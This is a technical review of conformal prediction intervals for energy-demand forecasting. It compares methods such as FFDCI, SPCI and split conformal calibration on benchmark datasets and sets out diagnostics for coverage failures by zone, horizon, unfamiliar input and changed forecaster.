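Manokhin uses a benchmark of one-step forecasts on 2,217 series, with a 95% target, to show what each of the three measures adds. The baseline was the last observed value plus and minus a conformal quantile of past changes. SPCI, which adapts to recent errors, had a better interval score than the baseline on 76% of the series. None of the methods reached the target, a shortfall the score alone would not reveal. The baseline covered 91% on average, SPCI 89% and conformalized quantile regression 86%. The methods with better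 scores also had narrower intervals, and the baseline's were 13% to 36% wider. If errors are normal, the two-point difference in coverage would make the baseline's intervals only about 6% wider than SPCI's, so SPCI's advantage is probably mostly real. For quantile regression, the five-point difference could make them about 15% wider.

Large series dominate an average of raw scores. Manokhin avoids this by counting the series each method wins and taking the median relative difference. An operator with 11 zones could do the same, or divide each zone's scores by that zone's typical error. Outliers also matter, particularly at a 99% target, where each megawatt outside the interval adds as much to the score as 200 megawatts of interval length, so a few storms can determine the ranking.

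### What to report

For each method on the same test period, the operator should record:

1. The coverage of the intervals as issued, next to the target.
2. Their average and median length.
3. Their average interval score.
4. The average length after scaling each method's widths to exactly 90% test coverage, along with the factor that this took.
5. All of these over at least five random seeds for the width model, as a mean and a spread, never as the best run. How much the width for the same hour varies between seeds belongs here as well.

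The operator needs several seeds even for the interval score, because picking the best of ten runs makes a method look better than it is on any measure. Errors within a week are correlated, so to judge whether a difference in score is more than luck, the operator can compute it for each week and see how often it changes sign.

If one method has the shorter matched length but another has the better score, the first probably achieves its shorter intervals by missing more often, or by a wider margin, in hours that are hard to forecast. Breaking down coverage by predicted width would confirm this.

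## How much the features help in experiments

Huang and Qiu provide the most direct evidence on feature-based widths for deep forecasters, from tests of FFDCI on 12 public datasets. They report coverage and average interval length for every method, but not interval scores or lengths at matched coverage. Many of the differences in length therefore need to be corrected for coverage before they can be used to judge how much the features help.

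### The benchmark

The weather data consist of 21 variables that a German station recorded every 10 minutes in 2020. The solar data give the output of 137 photovoltaic plants, also every 10 minutes. The electricity data are the hourly consumption of 321 clients, and the traffic data are hourly road occupancy at 862 sensors around San Francisco. The other datasets are four sets of transformer readings (hourly for ETTh1 and ETTh2, every 15 minutes for ETTm1 and ETTm2) and four sets of five-minute traffic counts from California (PEMS03, 04, 07 and 08).

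The forecasters were iTransformer, Leddam and SOFTS, three recent networks that forecast many variables at once. Each took the past 96 steps as input and forecast the next 96, which is four days for hourly data but 16 hours for the weather and solar data. Huang and Qiu did not tune the networks' settings. The target was 90% coverage.

FFDCI had four main competitors:

- ECI, the online rule that takes the size of a miss into account.
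- LPCI, which predicts error quantiles from recent errors.
- CT-SSF, which measures errors in feature space.
- TQA-E, which takes a quantile of all past errors and adjusts its level after misses.

Six more methods, including ACI, SPCI and plain split conformal calibration, appear in an appendix.

The long horizon gives FFDCI an advantage over methods that rely on past errors. When a forecast looks 96 steps ahead, the newest known error at that horizon comes from a forecast issued 96 steps ago, while the features describe the current input. This advantage should shrink at short horizons. LPCI was also handicapped because Huang and Qiu retrained it only every 200 steps to save time, whereas the original version retrains at every step.

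### Against the best competitor

Huang and Qiu count a method as valid if its coverage exceeds 88%, and they compare FFDCI with the valid competitor that has the shortest intervals. The interval lengths below are in each dataset's standardized units, averaged over the three forecasters.

| Dataset | FFDCI coverage | FFDCI length | Best valid competitor | Its coverage | Its length | FFDCI shorter by |
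|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 89.8% | 1.054 | CT-SSF | 88.1% | 1.322 | 20.3% |
| ETTh1 | 89.2% | 1.683 | TQA-E | 89.4% | 1.891 | 11.0% |
| Weather | 89.3% | 1.062 | ECI | 89.8% | 1.147 | 7.4% |
| ETTh2 | 87.3% | 1.194 | ECI | 89.6% | 1.273 | 6.2% |
| Electricity | 89.3% | 1.054 | LPCI | 89.0% | 1.061 | 0.6% |

The gain on electricity is too small to mean much, since changing the hidden size of the width model usually moved the average interval length by a few percent. LPCI did cover its worst client far less well, though. On ETTh2, FFDCI covers only 87.3%, which is below the 88% threshold. If errors are normal, reaching 89.6% coverage would require intervals 6.5% longer, which accounts for the whole difference in length from ECI.

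The features brought no clear benefit on ETTh2. With the larger step size that makes FFDCI valid on this dataset, its length is 1.344. Huang and Qiu call this competitive because the best baseline had 1.357, but ECI's length in their main table is 1.273. FFDCI with constant widths instead of the features also did better, with 89.6% coverage at a length of 1.290. SPCI, which learns only from past errors, reached about the same coverage as the original FFDCI (87.2%) at a length of 1.161.

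A hard threshold also removes competitors that are nearly as good. On ETTh1, LPCI had the same average length as FFDCI, 1.684, but covered 87.8% of outcomes, just below the 88% cutoff. FFDCI was therefore compared with TQA-E instead, which gave a gain of 11%. A fairer estimate is about 4%, the amount LPCI's intervals would have to lengthen to match FFDCI's coverage under normal errors. Even under the 88% rule, adding the appendix methods lowers the 11% gain to 6.1%, because ACI was valid at 88.2% with a length of 1.793.

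ETTm2 is the clearest case. Plain split conformal calibration, with one constant width and no updating, covered 87.6% at an interval length of 0.985. FFDCI covered 88.9% at 1.114, which is 13% longer for 1.3 more points of coverage. If the errors were normal, that gain would require only about 4% more length. Extra coverage seems to require more length on this dataset than normal errors imply, since adding the online offset to constant widths raised coverage to 89.7% and length to 1.160. Even allowing for this, FFDCI has no advantage over plain split conformal calibration here.

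FFDCI's advantage on the solar data shrinks but remains after adjusting for coverage. SPCI, which was excluded from the comparison, had 86.2% coverage and an interval length of 1.096. At FFDCI's coverage, SPCI's intervals would be about 1.21 long, so FFDCI's would still be 13% shorter.

### Removing the features

The competitors differ from FFDCI in many ways at once, so Huang and Qiu's ablation is a cleaner test of the features. They replaced the width model's output with the 90% quantile of the validation errors and kept the online offset. The intervals became longer on every dataset, by 4% to 42%. Coverage also rose on 11 of the 12 datasets, which explains part of the increase in length. The last column of the table shows the increase without that part, assuming normal errors.

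| Dataset | Coverage with features | Coverage without | Extra length without features | Extra length at equal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 89.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% | 42% |
| ETTh1 | 89.2% | 93.1% | 32.7% | 17% |
| PEMS08 | 88.7% | 89.8% | 14.0% | 10% |
| PEMS04 | 88.9% | 89.7% | 13.4% | 11% |
| PEMS03 | 88.7% | 89.4% | 12.2% | 10% |
| Traffic | 88.6% | 89.3% | 9.8% | 8% |
| PEMS07 | 89.6% | 90.1% | 9.6% | 8% |
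| ETTh2 | 87.3% | 89.6% | 8.1% | 1% |
| Weather | 89.3% | 90.5% | 7.0% | 3% |
| Electricity | 89.3% | 89.6% | 4.5% | 4% |
| ETTm1 | 89.4% | 90.3% | 4.2% | 1% |
| ETTm2 | 88.9% | 89.7% | 4.1% | 2% |

Correcting for differences in coverage lowers the median reduction in interval length from about 10% to about 8%. On solar power, the two versions have the same coverage, so the reduction stays at 42%. On ETTh1, the version without features covers 93.1%. Under normal errors, its higher coverage alone makes its intervals 13% longer, which leaves a reduction of about 17%. The correction is larger if errors have heavier tails, and with Laplace errors only about 10% would remain.

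The benefit also depends on the forecaster. On ETTh2, removing the features lengthened the intervals by 1.3% for iTransformer and by 12.9% for SOFTS. Huang and Qiu do not report the variation across random seeds, so it is hard to tell how much of this difference is due to chance.

The difference between day and night probably explains the size of the solar gain, with no need for a deep network. Solar plants produce nothing at night, so night forecasts are almost always right, and a constant-width interval is much wider than it needs to be then. Suppose that errors are zero in half the hours and normal with a standard deviation of 1 in the rest. A constant width reaches 90% overall coverage by covering 80% of daytime outcomes, with an average length of 2.56. A rule that uses only whether the sun is up can cover 90% of daytime outcomes with an average length of 1.64 over all hours. The constant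 intervals are 56% longer, a larger difference than Huang and Qiu measured.

None of their baselines sets a separate width for each hour of the day or fits a width model to the visible inputs alone. The ablation therefore shows that widths should vary with the situation, but not that the forecaster's internal features are the best way to recognize it. The grid operator can already calibrate hour by hour, so its gain from the features is probably smaller than the gain over a single constant width.

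### Removing the updates

Switching off the online offset lowered coverage by 1.1 points on solar power, 9.8 on the weather data, and amounts in between on the other ten datasets. Huang and Qiu conclude that coverage stays valid because of the updating, which is correct within FFDCI.

But FFDCI has no calibration step, so the offset also has to correct widths that were too narrow from the start, probably because the width model overfitted. On the weather data, the average interval width was 0.804 without the offset and 1.062 with it. Huang and Qiu did not test a version with features, a separate calibration set and no offset, which would show how much updating adds to a well-calibrated width model.

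### Changing the model instead

The experiments also compared FFDCI with two ways of getting intervals from the forecaster itself. One was Monte Carlo dropout, whose intervals were far too narrow. On the weather data, they were about an eighth as wide as FFDCI's. This is weak evidence about whether dropout can rank easy and hard cases, because nothing corrected the scale of its intervals. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (Schweizer, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction that uses the standard deviation of 100 dropout runs as a scale and calibrates it like any other scale model. The same procedure works for ensembles and quantile networks.

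The second alternative was to retrain each forecaster to output the 5% and 95% quantiles. Huang and Qiu stress how poorly the resulting intervals covered the weather data, but their results show that retraining did better on other datasets. The table gives results averaged over the three forecasters.

| Dataset | FFDCI coverage | FFDCI length | Retrained coverage | Retrained length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
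| Solar | 89.8% | 1.054 | 88.8% | 0.845 |
| ETTh1 | 89.2% | 1.683 | 88.5% | 1.518 |
| Electricity | 89.3% | 1.054 | 87.1% | 0.929 |
| Weather | 89.3% | 1.062 | 76.8% | 0.662 |

On solar power and ETTh1, the two datasets where features helped most, the retrained networks meet the 88% rule without calibration, and their intervals are 20% and 10% shorter than FFDCI's. This fits the concern that a network trained only on the mean can discard information about the spread, which retraining lets the features keep.

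The retrained networks still need correcting. On solar power, their coverage was 72% to 77% at the worst step ahead, while FFDCI's offset kept coverage above 89% at every step. Huang and Qiu also ran conformalized quantile regression, which corrects the retrained quantiles on validation data, but this didn't always make retraining competitive. With iTransformer on the weather data, its intervals covered 89.9% at a length of 1.014, slightly better than FFDCI's 89.4% at 1.061. On three of the California traffic sets, its intervals were 19% to 29% longer than FFDCI's, with coverage between 88% and 90.5%.

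So freezing the forecaster makes the intervals longer on some datasets, by up to a fifth of their length. An operator who can retrain should compare the frozen forecaster with a retrained version, using the same calibration and online updates for both.

### A baseline that needs no training

All the methods so far start from a trained network, but Manokhin's baseline needs no training. It puts a conformal interval around the last observed value. The benchmark has 2,217 series from nine public sources, recorded as often as every minute or as rarely as every day. Each method started with 800 observations, then forecast 300 more one step at a time, receiving each outcome before making the next forecast.

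The comparison counts the share of series on which the baseline had the better interval score.

| Competitor | Baseline better on | Median difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Quantiles of past values | 90% | Baseline 42% lower |
| NPTS, strong recency weighting | 73% | Baseline 22% lower |
| Conformal Seasonal Pools | 71% | Baseline 26% lower |
| Quantile regression | 48% | Baseline 2% higher |
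| Conformalized quantile regression | 44% | Baseline 9% higher |
| ACI | 33% | Baseline 10% higher |
| SPCI | 24% | Baseline 29% higher |

NPTS draws its predictions from past values and gives recent ones more weight. Conformal Seasonal Pools, an earlier method by Manokhin, draws on past values from the same point in the season. The baseline did better than both, about as well as ordinary quantile regression, and worse than methods that track changes in the size of the errors.

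The mix of series affects these figures. Road sensors around San Francisco supply 862 of the 2,217 series, and SPCI won on 96% of them. The baseline beat SPCI on about 37% of the remaining series, and on 71% of the 207 traffic series from Los Angeles.

The baseline looks strong partly because the learned methods were simple. They ran at default settings and shared a ridge regression on past values, a linear model with a penalty on large weights. None of the competitors in this part of the study was a deep network or used internal features. The results are a reason to be wary of weak baselines, but they don't show how a width model on a good deep forecaster would compare.

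The ranking reverses at longer horizons. In the running example, using the 3 a.m. demand of 11,000 MW as the forecast for 6 p.m. gives an error of about 7,000 MW. On four hourly datasets, the last value was the better forecast one step ahead, but the value from the same hour a day earlier was better from about two or three steps ahead. Coverage of the last-value intervals fell from 99% to 64% within the day, partly because the baseline uses the same interval width at every horizon. Calibrating each horizon separately would fix the coverage, but the intervals would be very long where the forecast is poor.

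Manokhin also tested methods on six datasets with forecasts of 24 hours or 30 days, and ranked them by the continuous ranked probability score, which averages the pinball loss over all quantile levels. Conformal Seasonal Pools ranked first of eight methods and the last-value baseline ranked last. The baseline's 95% intervals covered 76% of the actual values. A rule that uses either the last value or the last season at each horizon, whichever had the smaller typical error in the past, covered 84%.

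This part included a neural network, DeepNPTS, whose 95% intervals covered only 66% of outcomes. It was still slightly more accurate than the simple rule, with an average rank of 4.46 against 4.61. Its main fault was therefore calibration, which a correction on held-out data might have fixed.

For day-ahead demand, the operator should compare the whole system with a baseline that uses demand at the same hour a day or a week earlier, not the last value. The baseline should have conformal widths for each horizon. This comparison tests the forecaster and the width model together. To test the width model alone, the baseline should be the same frozen forecast with constant or hour-by-hour widths.

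### Gains from a better forecast

Shorter intervals can also come from smaller forecast errors. Achour and colleagues put intervals of constant width around the forecasts of three families of pretrained models, Lag-Llama, Chronos and TimesFM, on datasets that were not in the models' training data.

One dataset was hourly demand from ERCOT, the Texas grid operator. With 93 days of history and a 24-hour horizon, the foundation models had 1,720 hours for calibration. LightGBM, a standard library for boosted decision trees, trained on 80% of the usable data and kept about 400 hours. At a 90% target:

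| Model | Forecast error relative to last value | Coverage | Interval length relative to last value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 1.00 | 87.9% | 1.00 |
| LightGBM, 80% for training | 0.66 | 89.0% | 0.43 |
| LightGBM, 20% for training | 1.20 | 89.2% | 0.72 |
| TimesFM | 0.40 | 90.0% | 0.34 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.36 | 91.3% | 0.31 |

Chronos-Bolt's intervals were 30% shorter in megawatts than those of the better LightGBM model. The features in FFDCI contributed about 8% on the median dataset, so a better point forecaster can help several times as much as a better width model. The two gains can add up, since a width model can be added to either forecaster.

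The extra calibration data mattered most for short series. One dataset has 105 weeks of cash-machine withdrawals for each of 100 machines. Training LightGBM on 80% of the usable weeks left about 18 per machine to calibrate a four-week forecast. With 18 residuals, the conformal quantile is the largest residual, so the worst week alone set the interval width. TimesFM had 37 residuals and used the third largest. Its intervals were about half as wide (37.8 against 76.9), and both models covered about 97% of outcomes.

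With a full year of Texas data, the foundation models got worse coverage, even though they had 8,248 hours for calibration. At the 24-hour horizon, Chronos-Bolt covered 86.3%, TimesFM 2.0 85.8% and the original Chronos 82.7%, while LightGBM stayed at 89%. Achour and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the lack of exchangeability.

Chance could explain some of the shortfall. The test had 20 windows, or 480 hours at this horizon. If a day gives about as much information as three independent hours, measured coverage has a standard error of about four points. The same models also fell short at three and seven days, which makes chance alone less likely. More calibration data only reduces random variation and can't correct for a year whose errors differ from those of the test period.

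### When a learned scale loses to a constant width

A width model can also make intervals worse. In *Think Before You Forecast*, Liang, Hong and colleagues (2026) used six frozen pretrained forecasters, including Chronos-2, TimesFM and Sundial. For each input, they generated alternative forecasts by perturbing the input, applying small learned corrections and retrieving similar past episodes. A weighted combination of these alternatives usually improved the point forecast. They then tried several ways of putting intervals around the combined forecast.

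The experiments used six datasets and three random seeds. The table shows the weighted interval score over the 80%, 90% and 95% levels, relative to constant-width intervals around the original forecast. Lower scores are better.

| Method | Coverage at 90% | Length at 90% | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast, constant width | 89.9% | 2.168 | 1.000 |
| Original forecast, scale from past data | 89.7% | 2.254 | 1.022 |
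| Combined forecast, constant width | 89.8% | 2.126 | 0.985 |
| Combined forecast, learned scale | 89.8% | 2.276 | 1.018 |
| Combined forecast, calibrated candidate quantiles | 90.7% | 2.116 | 0.971 |

The third and fourth rows are directly comparable because they have the same forecast and coverage. With the learned scale, the intervals were 7% longer and the score 3% worse than with a constant width. After calibration, quantiles of the candidate forecasts scored about 1.4% better than the constant width. Without calibration, they covered only 31.4% of outcomes.

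Liang, Hong and colleagues built the scale from the candidate forecasts, in particular from their distance to the combined forecast, so their experiment does not test internal features. Their comparison also leaves out FFDCI. Disagreement among forecasts mostly measures how sensitive the forecaster is, and demand can be noisy even when the forecasts agree.

The result still applies to width models in general, because a varying width helps only if it follows the size of the forecast errors. Suppose that errors are normal and that their typical size lies between 0.6 and 1.65 times its median in about two thirds of hours. At 90% coverage, intervals with perfect widths would then be about 7% shorter on average than constant-width intervals. Real models also predict widths with some random error. If each predicted width is off by about 20% in either direction, the gain falls to about 2%. If it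 is off by 30%, the calibrated intervals are about 5% longer than constant-width ones.

This happens for two reasons. First, an hour whose interval is too narrow by chance loses more coverage than an hour whose interval is too wide by the same factor gains, so calibration has to widen every interval to compensate. Second, the random errors raise the average width directly, because multiplying a width by a given factor adds more than dividing by it removes. In this example, a width model shortens the intervals only if its random errors are less than about half as large as the real variation.

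On the solar data the real variation is very large, so even a rough width model does better than constant widths. On electricity and the transformer readings other than ETTh1, the variation appears to be small, and a noisy model can easily do worse. Averaging the widths from several training runs reduces the noise that differs between runs. With five runs and independent errors of 30%, the remaining error is about 13%, and the intervals in the example go from 5% longer than constant ones to about 5% shorter. Averaging can't remove errors that all five models learned from the same few heat waves in the fitting set.

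## Finding where the intervals cannot be relied on

A 90% target allows 876 misses in a year of hourly intervals. Coverage for the year would be 90% whether those misses fell on two or three hours of every day or on nearly every hour of five weeks in summer. The online offset shortens long runs of misses but does not prevent them. An operator can use six checks to look for failures that yearly coverage does not show, first on the test year and then regularly while the system is in use.

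### Kinds of input

Ideally, coverage would be 90% at every possible input, but in general no method can guarantee this with useful intervals without assumptions about the data's distribution. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) restates a theorem by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman about any method that achieves such coverage for every possible distribution. The method's intervals must have infinite expected length at almost every input that has zero probability of occurring exactly, such as a precise temperature.

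To see why, take one exact input x, such as a forecast temperature of 31.4172 degrees after a particular week of demand. Choose a range around x so small that the held-out data almost certainly contain no case inside it. Now imagine a second world that differs from ours only inside that range, where demand always equals some value y. The held-out data look the same in both worlds, so the method outputs the same interval at x. In the second world, that interval must contain y with probability 90%. This argument works for any y, so every value has about a 90% chance of lying inside the interval. The expected length is the sum of these chances over all values of y, which is infinite.

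A width model avoids this by assuming that inputs with similar features have similar errors. The theorem implies that calibration cannot correct for that assumption where it is false.

A weaker goal is 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of all cases. Intervals with 99% marginal coverage achieve this, because they miss only 1% of all cases, which is at most 10% of the cases in any such group. With normal errors, they are 57% longer than intervals with 90% marginal coverage. Barber and colleagues prove that no method without assumptions can do essentially better.

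Coverage in groups that the operator chooses in advance is attainable. Separate calibration for each hour of the day does this for groups that do not overlap. For overlapping groups, Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, calibrate all of them at once:

1. Give each group a coefficient. The cutoff for a case is the sum of the coefficients of the groups it belongs to.
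2. For a new case, take a possible outcome y, compute its score and add it to the n calibration scores.
3. Fit the coefficients to all n + 1 scores with the pinball loss.
4. Keep y in the interval if its score is at or below the fitted cutoff.

At the minimum of the pinball loss, changing one group's coefficient slightly cannot lower the loss, so about 90% of the scores in that group lie below their cutoffs. The new case took part in the fit like all the others, so it has the same chance of being covered. For independent cases with continuous scores, coverage in a group G satisfies

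1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X) | X ∈ G) ≤ 1 − α + m / ((n + 1) P(X ∈ G)),

where m is the number of groups. The operator might choose 24 hours of the day, two types of day and ten temperature bands, which makes 36 groups. With a year of calibration data, coverage in each temperature band would be between 90% and 94.1%. Calibrating every combination of the three separately would again leave too few cases for each.

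In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, ordinary quantile regression on the group indicators, which leaves the new case out of the fit, fell noticeably short of the target coverage when there was one group for every 10 or 20 calibration cases. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the approach that includes the new case to partial membership in a group and to groups that depend on the outcome. Coverage remains hard to ensure for rare groups. For a single calibration set, a bound in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) allows a shortfall ten times as large for a group with 1% of the cases as for one with 10%.

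Group coverage on the test year is easy to compute but noisy. *Colorful Pinball* (2025) recommends hundreds of cases per group for percentage-point precision. When there are many groups, the lowest measured coverage also tends to fall below the true coverage by chance. If 20 groups of 100 independent cases all have true coverage of 90%, the lowest measured coverage will typically be about 84%.

The same bias affects worst-slab coverage, which automatically searches for groups with low coverage. It projects the features onto many random directions and finds the range with the lowest coverage along any of them, considering only ranges that hold at least, say, 10% of the cases. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) describes a version that avoids this bias by finding the worst range on one part of the test data and measuring its coverage on another.

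Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) propose a more powerful check in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*. They train a classifier to predict from the input whether the interval will contain the outcome. If coverage is 90% for every input, no classifier can do better than always predicting 90%. In the simplest version, each test case scores hit − 0.9 if the classifier's prediction is above 90% and 0.9 − hit if it is below, where hit is 1 if the interval contains the outcome and 0 if not. The average score estimates how far coverage typically is from 90%, and apart from sampling noise it never overestimates this distance.

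In the running example, constant-width intervals have about 100% coverage in quiet hours and 70% at peak. A good classifier would score ⅔ × 10 + ⅓ × 20, or about 13 points. A score near zero is reassuring only if the classifier is flexible enough to detect the failures. *Co-optimization for Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses logistic regression and notes that its test can therefore miss nonlinear failures, such as low coverage in both very cold and very hot weather. Boosted trees would detect that pattern. Their inputs should include the hour, the temperature and the predicted width as well as the features.

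Braun and colleagues divide the test data at random. This is unsuitable for hourly demand because the classifier could predict a miss at 5 p.m. from one at 4 p.m. on the same day. The operator should hold out whole months instead. If the score stays well above zero, the operator should add the inputs that drive the classifier's predictions to the width model or use them as calibration groups.

### Single zones and horizons

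Average coverage can be close to the target even when coverage at one sensor is far below it. On the PEMS08 traffic counts, FFDCI covered 88.7% of outcomes on average but only 77.6% at the worst sensor. The gap is much larger without the online offset. On PEMS07, average coverage was 87.8%, but the worst sensor had 37.5%. With iTransformer as the forecaster, the average was 89.6% and the worst sensor had 37.0%.

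Updating therefore matters more for individual sensors than for the average, but it corrects them slowly. If the PEMS08 test period had 3,000 steps, then by the exact formula for the miss rate, 12.4 percentage points of excess misses with γ = 0.002 mean that the sensor's offset rose by about 0.74. The average half-width on this dataset is 0.57, so the width model was badly wrong for that sensor.

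Feature-based widths may even lower coverage for the worst variable. In Huang and Qiu's experiments, constant widths plus the offset gave higher coverage for the worst variable on 11 of the 12 datasets, including PEMS08, where it was 82.0% compared with 77.6% for feature-based widths. Part of the difference comes from the constant intervals being longer, which also covered about one percentage point more on average.

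Coverage failures at individual horizons were milder. On solar power without updating, coverage averaged 88.7% but fell to 81.7% at the worst step ahead. The offset almost closed this gap.

The operator should compute coverage for each of the 11 zones at each of the 24 horizons, which gives 264 figures. If each has a standard error of 1.4 points, as estimated earlier for a year of dependent hours, the lowest would be about 86% by chance alone. A zone with coverage well below 86%, or with low coverage at most horizons, needs its own calibration. If its coverage stays low, the zone may need its residuals scaled separately before the next fit, or its own width model.

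Intervals for different zones can also miss at the same time. Guo, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Delving into Non-Exchangeability for Conformal Prediction in Graph-Structured Multivariate Time Series*, note that series can be exchangeable individually but not jointly, because a regime change shifts many errors at once. In their tests on four traffic datasets, plain split conformal intervals covered between 89.5% and 90.6% of outcomes at a 90% target. These averages don't show whether the misses fell in the same hours.

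Counting the zones that miss in each hour shows whether zones tend to miss together. If misses were independent, five or more of the 11 zones would miss together in about 24 hours of the year. If this happened in several hundred hours, the operator could not count on reserves in one zone to help another. Separate intervals for each zone do not capture this risk, so the operator needs an interval for total demand, calibrated on the errors of the total forecast.

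### Stretches of time

Rolling coverage is the share of outcomes in the last 100 hours that fell inside their prediction intervals, recomputed every hour. The table shows, for each dataset, how many percentage points coverage over 100-step windows was from 90% on average. Huang and Qiu measured this with iTransformer as the forecaster.

| Dataset | ECI | ACI | PID control | FFDCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
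| Weather | 10.7 | 10.9 | 11.1 | 10.4 |
| ETTh2 | 10.3 | 10.6 | 10.9 | 9.8 |
| Solar | 9.1 | 7.5 | 8.4 | 7.2 |
| PEMS08 | 8.3 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| Electricity | 6.9 | 7.6 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| Traffic | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.5 |

The differences between datasets are larger than those between methods. If window coverage is roughly normal around 90%, a distance of 6.4 points means that about one window in ten has coverage below 80%. If misses were independent, about one window in a thousand would.

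However, independence is too strict a standard. Even ideal intervals have clustered misses at long horizons, because forecasts issued in consecutive hours for the next day all miss the same unexpected event. If the correlation between hits falls by a tenth with each hour separating them, coverage over 100 hours has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, so a single window at 70% is weak evidence of a problem. Over 30 days the standard deviation is about 5 points.

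The alarm level should therefore be based on the system's own past coverage. The operator can replay the calibration year with the same updates, record rolling coverage, and set the alarm at the level that 1% of the windows fell below. The operator can then use a 30-day window to confirm a drop in coverage seen in the 100-hour window.

Intervals can stay too narrow for days after errors suddenly grow. Suppose errors are normal and double in size overnight, perhaps because a large industrial customer has started running on an unpredictable schedule. Coverage drops from 90% to 59%. With a step size of 1% of the half-width, coverage is about 65% over the first 100 hours and takes about 13 days to climb back to 80%. If the cause is known and permanent, recalibrating on the errors since the change is faster than waiting for the offset to adjust. When errors shrink again, coverage stays near 100%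 for weeks and the intervals are wider than necessary.

### Unfamiliar inputs

A width model learns nothing about conditions missing from its fitting set. Suppose the hottest day in 2021 and 2022 reached 35 degrees, and the few hottest days happened to be easy to forecast, so the fitted width falls by 40 MW per degree at the top of that range. A network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged, is linear far from its data. At 41 degrees it could continue the line and predict a width 240 MW smaller than at 35 degrees, when the forecaster itself is least reliable.

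Cabezas, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores*, show the problem on artificial data with a single input and almost no training cases between 7 and 8. Split conformal intervals had valid marginal coverage but were far too narrow in that gap. This barely lowers average coverage, because few test cases fall there either.

Their remedy, EPICSCORE, fits a Bayesian model to part of the calibration data. The model predicts the distribution of the error size for each input and includes its own uncertainty about that distribution. If the predicted distribution is normal with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), the half-width is

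μ(x) + c·σ(x),

where the rest of the calibration data sets the constant c. With μ = 400 MW, σ = 300 MW and c = 1.5, the half-width is 850 MW. In an unfamiliar heat wave, σ might rise to 700 MW, which makes the half-width 1,450 MW. The guarantee is still only marginal, so coverage in the heat wave depends on how well the Bayesian model recognizes that it lacks data.

*CREDO* (2026) compares such methods by the interval length ratio, which is the average interval length on outlying inputs divided by the average on ordinary ones. In most settings, its intervals had coverage on outliers closer to the target than those of competing methods. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) adds uncertainty at the activations of a frozen network without changing its predictions. This suits a frozen forecaster, but the added uncertainty still needs calibration.

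A simpler test only flags unfamiliar inputs:

1. Standardize the features and compress them to about 20 numbers with principal components, all computed on the fitting set.
2. For each calibration case, compute the average distance to its ten nearest neighbors in the fitting set.
3. Set a threshold at the 99th percentile of these distances.
4. In use, flag every forecast whose distance exceeds the threshold.

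If nothing has changed, the test flags about 1% of hours. The operator should also run it on the inputs themselves, because the forecaster may map 41 degrees to almost the same features as 35.

The most distant 5% of hours in the test year are 438 cases. If coverage in this group is well below 90% and the interval length ratio is near or below 1, the intervals do not widen for unfamiliar inputs. For each flagged forecast, the operator can then use the larger of the predicted width and a fixed width from the hardest past hours, and tell the people who use the interval that it is a guess. If the share of flagged hours rises to 5% and stays there, a new fit that includes the recent data is needed.

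### A changed forecaster

The width model works only with the features of the exact forecaster that produced them. Retraining can rearrange the features completely without changing a single forecast. If the output layer is ŷ = Wz + b and A is any invertible matrix, then

ŷ = (WA⁻¹)(Az) + b,

so a network with features Az and output weights WA⁻¹ makes the same forecasts. Training from a new random start has no reason to arrive at the old arrangement.

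Suppose a width model predicts 300 + 500z₁ MW, where the feature z₁ is 0 at night and 2 at peak. The widths are then 300 MW at night and 1,300 MW at peak. If the retrained network swaps the positions of z₁ and another feature, z₂, which is 1 at night and 0 at peak, the widths become 800 MW at night and 300 MW at peak, while the point forecast still passes every accuracy test.

Fine-tuning usually moves the features less, but it also changes the errors. A new source of temperature forecasts or new scaling constants can have the same effect without changing the network's parameters.

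Long-run coverage is a poor way to detect any of this, because the offset pulls it towards 90% whatever the width model outputs. Two other checks work better. The operator can store 100 fixed inputs with their forecasts and features, and rerun the inputs every week. Any difference beyond rounding means the model has changed, so this check is particularly useful when a provider updates the model without notice. The operator can also compare the pinball loss of the predicted widths with that of hour-by-hour widths. If the predicted widths have had the lower loss for months and then have the higher one, something upstream has probably changed.

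After an update to the forecaster, the operator has to collect the features and residuals again, refit the width model, recalibrate it and reset the offset to zero. The old fitting set may no longer be usable. For example, if the new forecaster was trained on data up to 2023, its residuals for 2021 and 2022 are training residuals, which are too small. The operator can keep the old forecaster and its intervals in service while running the new one alongside to collect its errors. If the width model uses only visible inputs, recalibration may be enough, because those inputs keep their meaning.

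### Whole days instead of single hours

An operator who schedules generation for a day may want a band that contains demand in all 24 hours. Separate 90% intervals do not provide it. The 8% of days calculated earlier for independent misses is only one possibility. With dependent misses, the figure can be anywhere between 0 and 90%, since the intervals alone do not determine it. The operator can measure it by counting the test days without a miss. Perez-Diaz and colleagues list several ways to build a band for the whole path:

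- The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of steps, so each hour gets a 99.58% interval. This works for any dependence between hours, but with normal errors the intervals are 74% longer. Calibrated on one path per day for a year, each hour's width is simply the largest of its 365 scores.
- The Šidák correction uses 0.9^(1/24) = 99.56% per hour. It is marginally shorter and exact when the hours are independent.
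- Pathwise split conformal calibration scores each past day by its largest ratio |y − ŷ|/w over the 24 hours. With 365 days, the 330th smallest score becomes q, and the band is ŷ ± q·w for every hour. The band adapts to how strongly errors within a day move together. Dividing by w matters, because otherwise the peak hours would set the width for the whole day.
- A copula, a model of the dependence between hours that is separate from each hour's own distribution, turns hourly distributions into simulated days.
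- A forecaster that samples whole paths can score each path by its largest scaled distance from the center of the ensemble and set the band from the 90% quantile of these distances. The result reflects only the model's own uncertainty, so it needs pathwise calibration too.

Pathwise calibration is the natural choice for an operator with a frozen point forecaster and a width model. It needs no new model, and its guarantee holds if the days are exchangeable.

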